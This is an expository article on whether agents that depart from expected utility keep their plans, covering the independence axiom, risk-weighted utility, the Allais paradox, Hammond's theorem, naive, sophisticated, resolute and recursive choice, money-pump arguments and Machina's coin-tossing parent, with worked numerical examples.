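# Do agents that depart from expected utility keep their plans?

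## Plans, risk attitudes and four kinds of agent

Decision theory studies how agents choose, or should choose, when they do not know what their choices will bring. Its standard rule is to maximize expected utility. The agent assigns a number to how good each outcome would be, multiplies it by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total. Economists and philosophers have proposed many alternatives, partly because people often break this rule and partly because some ways of breaking it seem reasonable.

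Most rivals to expected utility began as rules for a single choice. Difficulties appear when an agent makes several choices in sequence and learns something between them. An agent that follows a rival rule can make a plan that covers both results of a coin toss, see the result, and then want to do something other than what it planned. Howard Raiffa used this as an argument against such agents in 1968, and Peter Hammond built a theorem on it in 1988. Defenders of the rivals have mostly replied that whether an agent departs from its plan depends on how it plans.

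### Expected utility and the independence axiom

A gamble is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. If it gives outcome x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂ and so on, and u is the agent's utility function, then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose an agent assigns utility 0 to nothing, 1 to $1 million and 2 to $5 million. An even chance of nothing or $5 million has expected utility 1, the same as a sure $1 million, although the gamble pays $2.5 million on average. The agent is averse to risk in money because the first million adds as much utility as the next four million combined, but it still maximises expected utility. Economists call such a utility function concave, and within expected utility theory, concavity is the only form that risk aversion can take.

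John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences fit the formula if they satisfy a short list of axioms. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) sets out, the agent can compare any two gambles, its preferences do not run in circles, no gamble is infinitely better than another, and the agent obeys the independence axiom. The last of these causes nearly all the trouble. For gambles A, B and C and any probability p above zero, it requires that

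A is at least as good as B if and only if (A with probability p, otherwise C) is at least as good as (B with probability p, otherwise C).

Expected utility satisfies this axiom automatically. The value of a mixture is the weighted average of the values of its parts, so C adds the same amount to both mixtures and doesn't affect which is better. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* gives the axiom a more intuitive reading, taken from the economist Mark Machina. An agent names either A or B before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets the one it named, and if it lands tails, the agent gets C either way. Since the choice matters only if the coin lands heads, the agent should name whichever of A and B it would take if there were no coin.

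### Weighting the worse outcomes more heavily

Some people who dislike risk do not seem to have a concave utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia article compares two coffee drinkers who both prefer one sure cup to an even chance of none or two. One cannot stomach a second cup. The other would enjoy the second as much as the first, but wants a guaranteed minimum and would risk it only for a very large possible gain. Expected utility theory has to give both the same concave utility function, which seems wrong for the second drinker.

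The curve also explains caution over small sums poorly. Matthew Rabin proved in 2000 that an expected-utility maximiser who would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 at every level of wealth must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do.

One way to describe the second coffee drinker is to leave u alone and change the weights. It helps to write expected utility differently first. Order the outcomes from worst to best. As *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains, expected utility equals the utility of the worst outcome plus each step up in utility, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Risk-weighted utility keeps this form and passes each of those probabilities through a function r:

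REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here u₁ is the lowest utility and Pᵢ is the probability of getting uᵢ or better. The function r never falls as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. John Quiggin proposed a rule of this form in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak defended it in 2013 as a rational way to choose. If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. If r is convex, so that its graph lies below the diagonal, improvements that occur only in a few lucky cases get less weight than their probability.

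If r(p) = p², the even chance of nothing or $5 million is worth 0 + r(0.5) × 2 = 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, whereas its expected utility is 1. The utilities are the same in both calculations, so the whole difference comes from the agent's attitude to risk itself.

The function r must act on the probability of getting *at least* a given amount. If the probability of each outcome were squared separately, a coin that pays $1 million on either side would absurdly be worth 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, half the value of $1 million for certain.

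An agent of this kind breaks the independence axiom in the following example. Option A is a sure $1 million, worth 1. Option B is a 2/3 chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, worth (2/3)² × 2, or about 0.89. The agent prefers A. Each option is then mixed half and half with a sure $5 million. The mixture with A pays at least $1 million, and $5 million half the time, so it is worth 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The mixture with B pays $5 million with probability 5/6, so it is worth (5/6)² × 2, or about 1.39. The agent now prefers the mixture with B, although both options were mixed with the same prize in the same proportion. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities prefers B to A (1.33 against 1) and the mixture with B to the mixture with A (1.67 against 1.5).

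The best-known evidence that people have roughly this sort of preference is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. The family extends beyond Buchak's theory to include CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average result over a fixed share of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of cases.

Agents can also depart from expected utility when they don't know the probabilities. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others, black or yellow in an unknown mix. Most people would rather bet on red than on black to win $100, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single assignment of probabilities to the three colours fits both preferences. Theorists call this dislike of unknown probabilities ambiguity aversion. In a common model, the agent has a set of probability assignments and judges each bet by its lowest expected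 utility in the set. If the prize has utility 1, the bet on red is worth 1/3 and the bet on black 0, because the urn might hold no black balls. "Black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" only 1/3. The model fits what most people choose, and it too violates Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence for bets on events.

### A small decision tree

The reversal between A and B becomes a change of mind when the coin lands before the agent chooses. A decision tree shows this. By convention, squares mark points where the agent chooses, and circles mark points where the outcome depends on chance.

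At the first square, the agent can either take a side offer, a single draw with an 80 per cent chance of $5 million and otherwise nothing, or enter a coin toss, shown as a circle. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets $5 million and has no further choice to make. If it lands tails, the agent reaches a second square and chooses between a sure $1 million and a draw with a two-in-three chance of $5 million.

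A plan names a choice for every square that the agent might reach, so there are three plans here. With r(p) = p², their values at the outset are:

- take the side offer: 0.8² × 2 = 1.28
- enter the toss, and take the $1 million after tails: 1.25
- enter the toss, and take the draw after tails: 1.39

The plan to toss and then draw is best. But if the coin lands tails and the agent reconsiders, the $1 million is worth 1 to it and the draw 0.89, so it now prefers the money.

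The agent has violated *dynamic consistency*, which holds when the plan an agent preferred at the outset is still the one it prefers at every later point the plan reaches. This agent knew from the start that the coin might land tails, and its plan covered that case.

When the agent reconsidered after tails, it relied on *consequentialism*, which for decision trees means that choice at any point depends only on what can still happen. (This is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name.) The agent compared the million with the draw and ignored the $5 million it would have won on heads.

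The agent assumed *reduction* at the start, when valuing the plan to toss and then draw. Reduction is the assumption that a gamble over gambles is worth the same as the one-step gamble with the same overall probabilities. The agent multiplied through the tree (1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6) and valued the plan as a single gamble with a five in six chance of $5 million.

Etchart-Vincent (2002), in *Adequate Moods for non-EU Decision Making in a Sequential Framework*, states a result that links these properties and goes back to Hammond. Suppose an agent can rank all gambles without cycles, has continuous preferences, and satisfies consequentialism and reduction. Then it is dynamically consistent if and only if it obeys the independence axiom. The equivalence holds because reduction makes the choice of a plan a choice between two mixtures, while consequentialism makes the later choice one between the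 gambles A and B alone. Dynamic consistency requires the two choices to agree, which is the same requirement as the independence axiom.

Hammond took the theorem as an argument for expected utility, because he regarded consequentialism as a principle of rationality. Etchart-Vincent points out that it can equally well be read as showing that an agent that violates independence can stay dynamically consistent if it gives up consequentialism or reduction. The argument then has to be about whether giving up either one is reasonable.

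An observer who sees only the choice after tails cannot tell whether the agent has changed its mind, because the observer cannot see the agent's plan. Etchart-Vincent addresses this by pairing the tree with a version in which the agent must commit to every choice before the coin falls. If the agent picks the draw in one version and the million in the other, it is dynamically inconsistent.

### Four ways through the tree

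**The naive agent** adopts whichever plan it now likes best and does not foresee that it may change its mind. It turns down the side offer and enters the toss, intending to take the draw. If the coin lands tails, the agent takes the $1 million instead. By its own standards at the outset, it has followed a course worth 1.25 after refusing one worth 1.28. Borissov, Pakhnin and Wendner (2021), in *The Neoclassical Growth Model with Time-Inconsistent Decision Making and Perfect Foresight*, credit Robert Pollak with introducing the naive agent and its sophisticated counterpart by name in 1968. Other authors call the naive agent myopic.

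**The sophisticated agent** predicts what it will do later and chooses the best plan among those it will carry out. It sees that after tails it would take the money, so it rules out the plan to toss and then draw, and accepts the side offer at 1.28. The idea comes from Strotz (1955), *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, which also named a second remedy, precommitment. An agent precommits by taking a step now that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. Our agent would pay something for a binding contract to take the draw after tails, since the contract would raise its prospects from 1.28 to 1.39.

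Writers disagree about whether to call such an agent dynamically consistent. Lotito says that it doesn't violate dynamic consistency, because it always does what it planned. Etchart-Vincent says that it does, because it could not carry out the plan it liked best, and that it achieves only a weaker consistency of behaviour. Etchart-Vincent is right under the definition above, which concerns preferences. But both agree that the agent keeps the plan it adopts, and for many purposes that is more useful to know than whether the agent meets the definition.

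**The resolute agent** carries out the plan it judged best at the start, even when a fresh comparison would favour something else. It enters the toss, and after tails it takes the draw, even though it values the draw by itself less than the million. It gets the full 1.39 without paying anyone to bind it to the plan. Edward McClennen worked out this form of choice in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. The agent gives up consequentialism, because what it does after tails depends on a plan it made when heads was still possible.

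McClennen argues that a resolute agent keeps to its plan once the coin has landed because its earlier and later selves both stand to gain from a policy of keeping plans. Etchart-Vincent finds resolute choice better than sophistication as a standard of rationality but less certain as a description of people. In the few experiments she cites, subjects' choices were closer to consequentialism than to dynamic consistency. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) offers a less demanding version, in which the agent needs no willpower because risks it has already borne still shape its preferences.

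All these agents accept reduction, but **the recursive agent** does not. It starts at the end of the tree and works backwards, replacing each later gamble with its value. The draw after tails is worth 0.89, so the agent treats the plan to toss and then draw as an even chance of 0.89 or 2, and values it at 0.89 + 0.25 × 1.11, about 1.17. That is less than the 1.25 it gives to tossing and then taking the money. It therefore prefers taking the money from the outset and does not change its mind after tails.

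Uzi Segal developed this approach in 1990. Its drawback is that the same five-in-six chance of $5 million is worth 1.39 in one step but 1.17 in two. Etchart-Vincent notes that most authors keep reduction as a necessary tool of calculation, although people seem to violate it often in experiments.

| Agent | What it does | Value at the outset | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Enters the toss; takes the $1 million after tails | 1.25 | Dynamic consistency |
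| Sophisticated | Takes the side offer | 1.28 | Dynamic consistency of preference, though it keeps its plan |
| Resolute | Enters the toss; takes the draw after tails | 1.39 | Consequentialism |
| Recursive | Takes the side offer | 1.28 | Reduction |

The sophisticated agent and the recursive agent make the same choice here for different reasons, but they respond differently to the binding contract. The recursive agent would refuse the contract even if it were free, because signing would commit the agent to a course of action that it values at only 1.17.

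### Why this is not impatience

Much of this vocabulary comes from a problem in which Strotz deliberately set aside risk and uncertainty. He asked whether a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, and gives less weight to more distant pleasures, would stick to the plan when later dates arrived.

Suppose someone gives every later pleasure half the weight of a present one, and must choose between 10 units of enjoyment in thirty days and 15 units in thirty-one. Today both are in the future, so they count as 5 and 7.5, and the person prefers to wait for the larger one. On the thirtieth day the 10 units count in full while the 15 still count as 7.5, so the person no longer wants to wait. Strotz proved that, in his model, a person who keeps replanning is sure to confirm the original plan only if the discount rate is constant, so that the relative weight of any two dates stays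 the same as they come nearer. Borissov and colleagues report that many laboratory and field studies instead find higher discount rates over short delays than over long ones.

Shefrin (2025) classes both procrastination and abandoning a plan about risks as dynamic inconsistency. In both cases the agent drops its own plan, but the causes are different. Nothing in the coin tree refers to a date. The agent has the same u and r before and after the toss, and receives its money only at the end. The toss changes only which outcomes are still possible, so a constant discount rate would not keep the agent to its plan. Even if the whole tree ran in under a minute, so that impatience had almost no effect, the agent that preferred the draw before the toss would still prefer the million after tails. Conversely, an expected-utility maximiser with a falling discount rate will abandon plans even when no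 chance is involved.

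## The Allais choice made in two steps

The French economist Maurice Allais first presented his choices between gambles at a conference in Paris in 1952. His prizes were in francs, but later writers usually use dollars. The first choice is between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, and both gambles otherwise pay nothing.

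Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second, a pattern economists call the Allais paradox. They can give a sensible reason for this. In the first choice, the gamble adds a chance of ending up with nothing when they could have been rich for certain. In the second, they will probably get nothing whichever option they take, and 10% is hardly different from 11%, so they may as well try for the larger prize.

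The trouble is easier to see with 100 numbered tickets, one of which the agent will draw.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, gamble | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

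Within each choice, both options pay the same on tickets 12 to 100. On tickets 1 to 11, the two choices are identical. An expected-utility maximiser must therefore choose the safe option both times or the gamble both times, unless it is indifferent. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, the gamble has an expected utility of 1.09 against 1 for the safe option in the first choice, and 0.20 against 0.11 in the second. The gap is 0.09 in both choices. Other utilities would change its size, but it would still be the same in both.

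The risk-weighted agent with r(p) = p² chooses as Allais expected people to. It values the certain million at 1 and the first gamble at 0.99² + 0.10² = 0.9901. In the second choice, it values the safe option at 0.11² = 0.0121 and the gamble at 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. In both choices, the 10% chance of an extra $4 million adds 0.01. But giving up certainty for a 99% chance of at least $1 million subtracts 0.0199, while lowering that chance from 11% to 10% subtracts only 0.0021.

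### One draw, then a choice

In a 1968 argument, Howard Raiffa split each of these gambles into two steps. The first step is a draw that gives the agent a fixed prize with probability 0.89. With probability 0.11, the agent instead goes on to the second step, where it chooses between $1 million for sure and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

The agent can plan "safe" or "gamble". If the fixed prize is $1 million, the two plans have the same overall odds as the options in Allais's first choice, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10. If the fixed prize is nothing, they match the options in his second choice. A fixed prize of $5 million, which Allais did not consider, is a useful comparison.

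| Fixed prize | Value of planning "safe" | Value of planning "gamble" | Preferred plan | Preferred option at the choice point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0121 | 0.0200 | gamble | gamble (1.653 against 1) |
| $1 million | 1 | 0.9901 | safe | gamble (1.653 against 1) |
| $5 million | 1.7921 | 1.9602 | gamble | gamble (1.653 against 1) |

At the choice point, the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2, or 1.653, regardless of the fixed prize. So when the fixed prize is $1 million, a naive agent plans to take the sure million but takes the gamble if it reaches the choice point. By its initial standards, the course it follows is worth 0.9901, while the one it planned was worth 1.

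Here the agent plans to take the money and then prefers the risk, the reverse of its switch in the coin-toss tree, so loss of nerve can't be the general explanation. The agent switches because the probability it weights changes. At the outset, the extra $4 million has probability 0.10, which the agent squares to get 0.01. At the choice point, the probability is 10/11, which squares to 0.83.

When the fixed prize is nothing, the agent plans to gamble and does gamble. The same two options lie ahead at the choice point in each tree, so an agent that looks only at what lies ahead will choose the same way in both. An agent with Allais preferences plans differently for the two trees, so choosing the same way in both will break one of those plans. A more cautious agent might take the sure million at the choice point, which would keep its plan when the fixed prize was $1 million but break it when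 the fixed prize was nothing.

The agent with r(p) = p² departs from expected utility, but it never changes its mind when the fixed prize is the worst outcome, whatever gambles it meets later. A 0.11 chance of reaching the choice point multiplies each later probability by 0.11. Because r squares probabilities, this multiplies the value of every later option by 0.0121, so the order of the options stays the same.

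This is a special feature of powers of p. Suppose an agent has another risk-averse weighting function, r(p) = p/(2 − p), and the gamble at the choice point is a 65% chance of $5 million. At that point, the agent values the gamble at 0.96 and prefers the sure million. At the outset, with nothing as the fixed prize, it values planning to gamble at 0.074 and planning to take the million at 0.058. It therefore plans to gamble but later takes the million. Testing both agents only in trees where the fixed prize is nothing would reveal that this agent departs from its plans, but not that the first one does.

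### Hammond's theorem

Raiffa's argument deals with one pattern of preferences. In *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, Hammond (1988) asked what follows if an agent behaves coherently across all decision trees. He considered rules that specify one or more acceptable options at every choice point of every tree.

The main premises below follow the wording of a plain-language summary that Grilo (2026) posted online in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*. An AI model wrote the summary, and Hammond approved it.

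1. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however different their shapes.
2. At any choice point, the agent does what it would do if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
3. The rule covers every finite tree that anyone could construct from the consequences in question.
4. Small changes in the probabilities do not abruptly make an acceptable option unacceptable.

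Hammond calls the first premise consequentialism and the second consistency, but most later writers use these words differently. They use "consequentialism" for his second premise, the rule that choice depends only on what can still happen. His first premise takes the place of both reduction and dynamic consistency. It requires the agent's conduct over a whole tree to match what it would choose if it could pick the overall odds in a single step.

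Hammond proved that the first three premises hold exactly when the agent's behaviour fits a complete and transitive ranking that obeys the independence axiom and a restricted form of the sure-thing principle. If the fourth premise also holds, the agent maximises expected utility.

The proof can start by showing that the agent cannot have cyclical preferences. Suppose it would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If it is offered all three at once, it must find at least one acceptable, say A. Now suppose it can either take B immediately or go on to a choice between A and C. At that later choice it takes C, by premise 2, so it never ends up with A. But the achievable consequences are the same, so premise 1 requires A to remain acceptable, which is a contradiction. Rearranging the stages gives the same contradiction for B and for C.

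Gul and Lantto (1990), in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, give a short argument for independence using two trees. In the first tree, the agent chooses between gambles P and Q. In the second, it reaches that same choice with probability α and otherwise gets a third gamble, R. By premise 2, it chooses the same way in both trees. By premise 1, its choice in the second tree must match its choice between the mixture of P with R and the mixture of Q with R, so it ranks the mixtures as it ranks P and Q. The ranking, independence and continuity are together the conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so adding continuity gives expected utility.

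The theorem shows that an observer can describe the agent's behaviour with a complete ranking, but not that the agent has one in mind when it deliberates. A rule that accepts either of two options might belong to an agent that finds them equally good, or to one that cannot compare them and picks arbitrarily. Anthony DiGiovanni made a version of this point in the discussion under Grilo's post. This ambiguity doesn't affect the argument for independence when the agent strictly prefers one gamble to the other, as it does in the Allais case.

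### Which premise each agent gives up

Later writers separated the assumptions that Hammond had combined. Etchart-Vincent states that dynamic consistency, consequentialism and reduction together imply independence, a result that uses the framework of Karni and Schmeidler (1991), *Atemporal dynamic consistency and expected utility theory*. The title of Volij (1994), *Dynamic Consistency, Consequentialism and The Reduction of Compound Lotteries*, lists the same three conditions.

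A series of comparisons leads from Allais's first choice to his second, and each step relies on one condition. If all the conditions held, the agent would give the same answer in every comparison. An agent with Allais preferences starts with "safe" and ends with "gamble", so it must switch at some step.

| Comparison | Naive or sophisticated | Resolute | Recursive | Condition linking it to the next line |
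|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allais's first choice, in one step | safe | safe | safe | reduction |
| Plans, fixed prize $1 million | safe | safe | gamble | dynamic consistency |
| Choice point, fixed prize $1 million | gamble | gamble forgone, safe taken | gamble | consequentialism |
| Choice point, fixed prize nothing | gamble | gamble | gamble | dynamic consistency |
| Plans, fixed prize nothing | gamble | gamble | gamble | reduction |
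| Allais's second choice, in one step | gamble | gamble | gamble | |

The naive and sophisticated agents' preferences change between planning and choosing, so these agents give up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent foresees that it will gamble if it reaches the choice point, but Raiffa's tree offers no other course, so it too ends up with 0.9901. It would pay a little for a contract that removed the gamble.

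The recursive agent switches at the first step. It replaces the later gamble with its value of 1.653 and treats the tree as an 89% chance of 1 and an 11% chance of 1.653. It values this at 1 + 0.0121 × 0.653, or about 1.008, which is more than 1, so it plans to gamble from the start. But it would turn down the same overall odds offered in one step, because it values them at 0.9901.

The resolute agent takes the sure million if the fixed prize was $1 million, and the gamble if the fixed prize was nothing. It chooses differently between the same two options because of a prize it can no longer win.

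Each of the three responses has had advocates. In *Are Counterfactual Decisions Relevant for Dynamically Consistent Updating under Nonexpected Utility?*, Wakker (1997) reports that Edi Karni and Zvi Safra defended sophisticated choice, while Simon Grant, Atsushi Kajii and Ben Polak gave up reduction. He says the most common response was to follow Machina and McClennen in giving up consequentialism.

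Wakker also points out that a resolute agent has a lot to keep track of. It must list every plan in the tree, work out the overall odds of each, choose the plan with the best odds and follow it throughout. Its choice now may depend on every event that might have happened earlier but didn't, and on what it would have chosen if those events had happened.

In Wakker's example, an event E has an even chance of occurring. If E occurs, the agent chooses between an even chance of $112, an even chance of $100 and a sure $40. If E does not occur, it chooses between an even chance of $100 and a sure $40. A losing gamble pays nothing. Wakker uses a rank-dependent rule with weights that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated from experiments. Under this rule, the best plan is to choose the gamble on $112 if E occurs and the gamble on $100 if it does not.

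Without the $112 option, the best plan becomes $40 in either case, because that is the only plan with no risk. So after E the agent takes the sure $40 over the chance of $100. But if it had been committed to the gamble in the other branch, it would have taken the chance of $100 after E. Wakker argues that this is the natural way for a resolute agent to update its preferences. He adds that anyone who finds it objectionable should blame resolute choice, not his analysis.

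### Charging the agent for its preferences

Critics of Allais preferences often use a money pump to argue that it matters if an agent changes its mind. A money pump is a set of offers that leads an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson (2022) builds one to support independence in *Money-Pump Arguments*, and it works with the numbers from Raiffa's tree.

Suppose the agent is already due to receive $1 million whichever ticket it draws. Before the draw, a trader offers to go away for a small fee. If the agent refuses and then draws one of tickets 1 to 11, the trader will offer to exchange the million for a 10/11 chance of $5 million. If the agent draws any other ticket, it keeps the million and the trader makes no further offer.

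A sophisticated agent reasons backwards. If it gets the second offer, it will accept, because 1.653 is more than 1. Refusing to pay the fee therefore gives it a prospect worth only 0.9901. Paying leaves it with $1 million minus the fee for certain, which is better as long as the fee lowers its utility by less than 0.0099. If utility rises evenly over the first million dollars, it will pay up to about $9,900, even though it could have kept the whole million by refusing both the fee and the second offer.

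Of the four agents, only the sophisticated one pays the fee. The naive agent refuses because it expects to turn down the exchange. If the trader then offers the exchange, the agent accepts and ends up with a gamble it did not want at the outset. The recursive agent likes the prospect of the exchange, which it values at 1.008, so it sees no reason to pay the trader to leave. The resolute agent turns down both offers and keeps the million.

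Gustafsson needs four premises to conclude from this sale that the agent's preferences are irrational. The first is that a rational agent that knows what offers are coming does not pay for what it could keep by turning them all down. The second is that preferences that would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation are irrational in every situation, even if the agent never meets such a trader. The third is that a strict preference survives a small enough fee. The fourth, which he calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that the rationality of an option depends only on the parts of the tree that the agent can still reach.

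A defender of the sophisticated agent might question the first of these. Gustafsson counts "say no twice" as an available plan because nothing physically prevents the agent from following it. But the agent predicts that it would not follow this plan, so it sees the fee as protection against its later choice. This reasonably explains why the agent pays, though it is a weaker defence of the agent's preferences, since the only danger is the agent's own future conduct.

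The pump also relies on foresight. Reasoning backwards through a tree usually requires assuming that the agent will act rationally at every later point, even one it could reach only by acting irrationally. This is strange, because an agent that has just made a mistake has some reason to expect another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* by using trees in which the move selected by backward reasoning always ends the agent's dealings. In these trees, we need only assume that the agent stays rational, and trusts itself to stay rational, at points it can reach by rational moves.

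The trader's offers have this form. Suppose it were rational to refuse to pay the fee. Then the agent could expect to choose rationally at the second offer, and it would accept the exchange. But that makes refusing worse than paying, so refusing is not rational. This argument doesn't depend on what the agent would do after an irrational choice. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue against treating unknown probabilities differently from known ones, and they also avoid assuming that agents expect to choose rationally after an irrational choice.

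An agent could have Allais preferences and still be indifferent at the choice point. Gustafsson has a second scheme for this case, adapted from one in Raiffa's book. A coin is tossed, and the agent gets the safe option from Allais's second choice on heads or the gamble from his first on tails. A trader then offers to exchange this for the other option in the same Allais choice, for a small fee. An agent with Allais preferences accepts whether the coin lands heads or tails.

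But the exchanges leave the agent with the same overall chances, minus the fee. Before the toss, it has a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, with or without them. An agent that foresees the exchanges will pay a smaller fee before the toss to make the trader go away, and so again pays for what it could have kept for free.

How much these schemes prove depends on the version of independence. Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that the versions need different assumptions and give different amounts of support to expected utility. The first pump works against an agent that strictly reverses its preference between two gambles when both are mixed with the same third gamble. By itself, it does not work against an agent that prefers A to B but is indifferent between the mixtures,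 and ruling out strict reversals is not enough to derive expected utility.

The trader can exploit the indifferent agent by making A slightly worse, but still better than B. A mixture of the worsened A with C is worse than the original mixture of A with C, and so worse than the mixture of B with C. This gives the strict reversal the trader needs. The step requires further assumptions, including that preferences are complete and transitive, and that an agent dislikes having one possible prize replaced by a worse one.

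### Whether the premises assume the conclusion

Machina, as quoted by Gul and Lantto, objects to arguments of this kind on the ground that consequentialism is "a dynamic version of the very separability that non-expected utility maximizers reject". Independence requires the agent to compare what tickets 1 to 11 pay without regard to what tickets 12 to 100 pay. Consequentialism requires the same thing after the draw has ruled out tickets 12 to 100. Someone with Allais preferences rejects the first requirement and has no obvious reason to accept the second. Gustafsson's separability premise is open to the same objection.

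The objection is right about the logic, but consequentialism is more appealing than independence. Before the draw, the agent may still get the fixed prize, so it is reasonable to care how that prize combines with the others. Many people who would reject independence on first reading would agree that once the draw has ruled that prize out, it should not affect what the agent does next. Consequentialism can therefore still give them a reason to reconsider rejecting independence.

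Gustafsson also argues directly against resolute choice. He thinks the agent acts irrationally at that moment if it sticks to its plan while preferring, all things considered, to abandon it. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it avoids the trader only by giving up the preferences that were under attack. It might instead care about keeping its plans, so that taking the gamble now counts as "the gamble, after breaking my plan". Gustafsson replies that a past decision is no reason to do anything once the reasons for making it have gone. A resolute agent would dispute that, because it adopted the plan to get better odds overall and can get them only by following through.

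The proposal to count plan-breaking as part of the outcome raises a difficulty for Hammond too. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, follows Hammond in holding that consequences should include everything the agent may care about. He imagines someone leaving a heated discussion who will slam the door only if staying would have led the other person to start shouting. This person is a consequentialist if consequences include what the other person would have done, but not if they include only what actually happens.

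An Allais chooser can use the same move. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may be a worse outcome than getting nothing when that was likely anyway. If so, the two Allais choices do not share the same prizes, and the usual pattern need not violate independence. But the theorem then implies little about preferences over money. For it to imply more, we have to specify which differences between outcomes a rational agent may care about, and Hammond's premises do not specify them. Gustafsson accepts that such limits are needed and admits that they go beyond a purely formal decision theory.

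Gul and Lantto look for a weaker condition that even a critic of consequentialism might accept. They suggest that if an option was among the agent's favourites at the start and is still available, and no new options have appeared, the agent should still be willing to choose it. Disappointment does not justify refusing it, because the agent has lost nothing it wanted more.

The agent with r(p) = p² fails this test. Let S be a sure sum with utility 0.5, which is also the value the agent gives to an even chance of $5 million or nothing. The agent can take S at once or toss a coin. Tails gives it the even chance, and heads lets it choose between S and the even chance. Taking S at once is worth 0.5. Tossing the coin and choosing the even chance after heads is also worth 0.5, because the agent then gets the even chance either way. But tossing the coin and choosing S after heads is worth only 0.375.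 A resolute agent that tosses the coin must therefore refuse S after heads, even though taking S at once was tied for best and S is still on offer.

Gul and Lantto consider dynamically consistent agents with continuous preferences who prefer better odds of better prizes. They prove that such an agent passes the test exactly when its preferences satisfy *betweenness*, which means that if it is indifferent between two gambles, it is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two. Betweenness is weaker than independence and is compatible with Allais preferences, but not with the weighting function r(p) = p².

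## The parent who tosses a coin for a treat

Betweenness also rules out a preference most people would approve of. Machina describes a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She does not mind which of them gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. An agent that satisfies betweenness and is indifferent between the two results would not prefer the toss.

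Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, trace the example to the economist Peter Diamond, who used a similar one in 1967 to argue against John Harsanyi's version of utilitarianism. Harsanyi's theory implies that tossing the coin is no better than giving the treat to one child without a toss.

Let p be Abigail's overall chance of getting the treat, so that Benjamin's is 1 − p, and suppose the mother values any way of deciding at

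V(p) = p(1 − p).

Giving the treat outright to either child is worth 0. A fair coin is worth 0.25, the highest value possible, and a 70:30 draw is worth 0.21.

The formula has a rationale. Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that the chance of a good often has diminishing marginal value, so that an even chance is worth more than half as much as certainty. Suppose the mother values a chance q for either child at q − q²/2. Certainty is then worth 0.5, and an even chance is worth 0.375, or three quarters as much. Adding the values for the two children gives 1/2 + p(1 − p), and the constant 1/2 doesn't affect any comparison.

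The mother tosses the coin, with heads for Abigail and tails for Benjamin, and it lands heads. Benjamin asks her to toss again. If she considers only what can still happen, giving Abigail the treat is worth V(1) = 0 and another toss is worth V(0.5) = 0.25. So she tosses again, and faces the same comparison after every toss. Neither child ever gets the treat. If each toss cost her a penny, she would keep paying forever to return to where she started.

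In Machina's story, the mother refuses to toss again, telling Benjamin that he has had his chance. Her refusal is consistent with the formula if p is Abigail's chance over the whole procedure. If the mother gives Abigail the treat after heads, that chance is 0.5 and the procedure is worth 0.25. If she tosses again after heads, Abigail needs two heads in a row, so her chance falls to 0.25 and the procedure is worth only 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

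This comparison depends on what she would have done after tails. If she had announced that she would toss twice and count only the second toss, Abigail's chance would still be 0.5, and the second toss would do no harm. The procedure is unfair because she tosses again only when Benjamin has lost.

Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991) point out in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences* that the problem is harder if the mother slightly favours one child. Suppose she would be slightly happier for Abigail to have the treat, so we add 0.1p to her formula. She still prefers a fair toss (0.3) to giving the treat to Abigail (0.1) or Benjamin (0). But if the coin lands tails and she ignores the past, she will never choose to give it to Benjamin. If she counts the whole procedure, giving it to him is worth 0.3, tossing again 0.2625 and giving it to Abigail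 0.1, so she gives it to Benjamin.

### Risks already borne

Under Machina's general rule, an agent evaluates its remaining options together with the branches that did not occur. Suppose the agent had a probability s of reaching its present choice and would otherwise have received some gamble R. It chooses the available option Z for which the whole gamble "Z with probability s, otherwise R" would have been best at the outset, even though it can no longer receive R.

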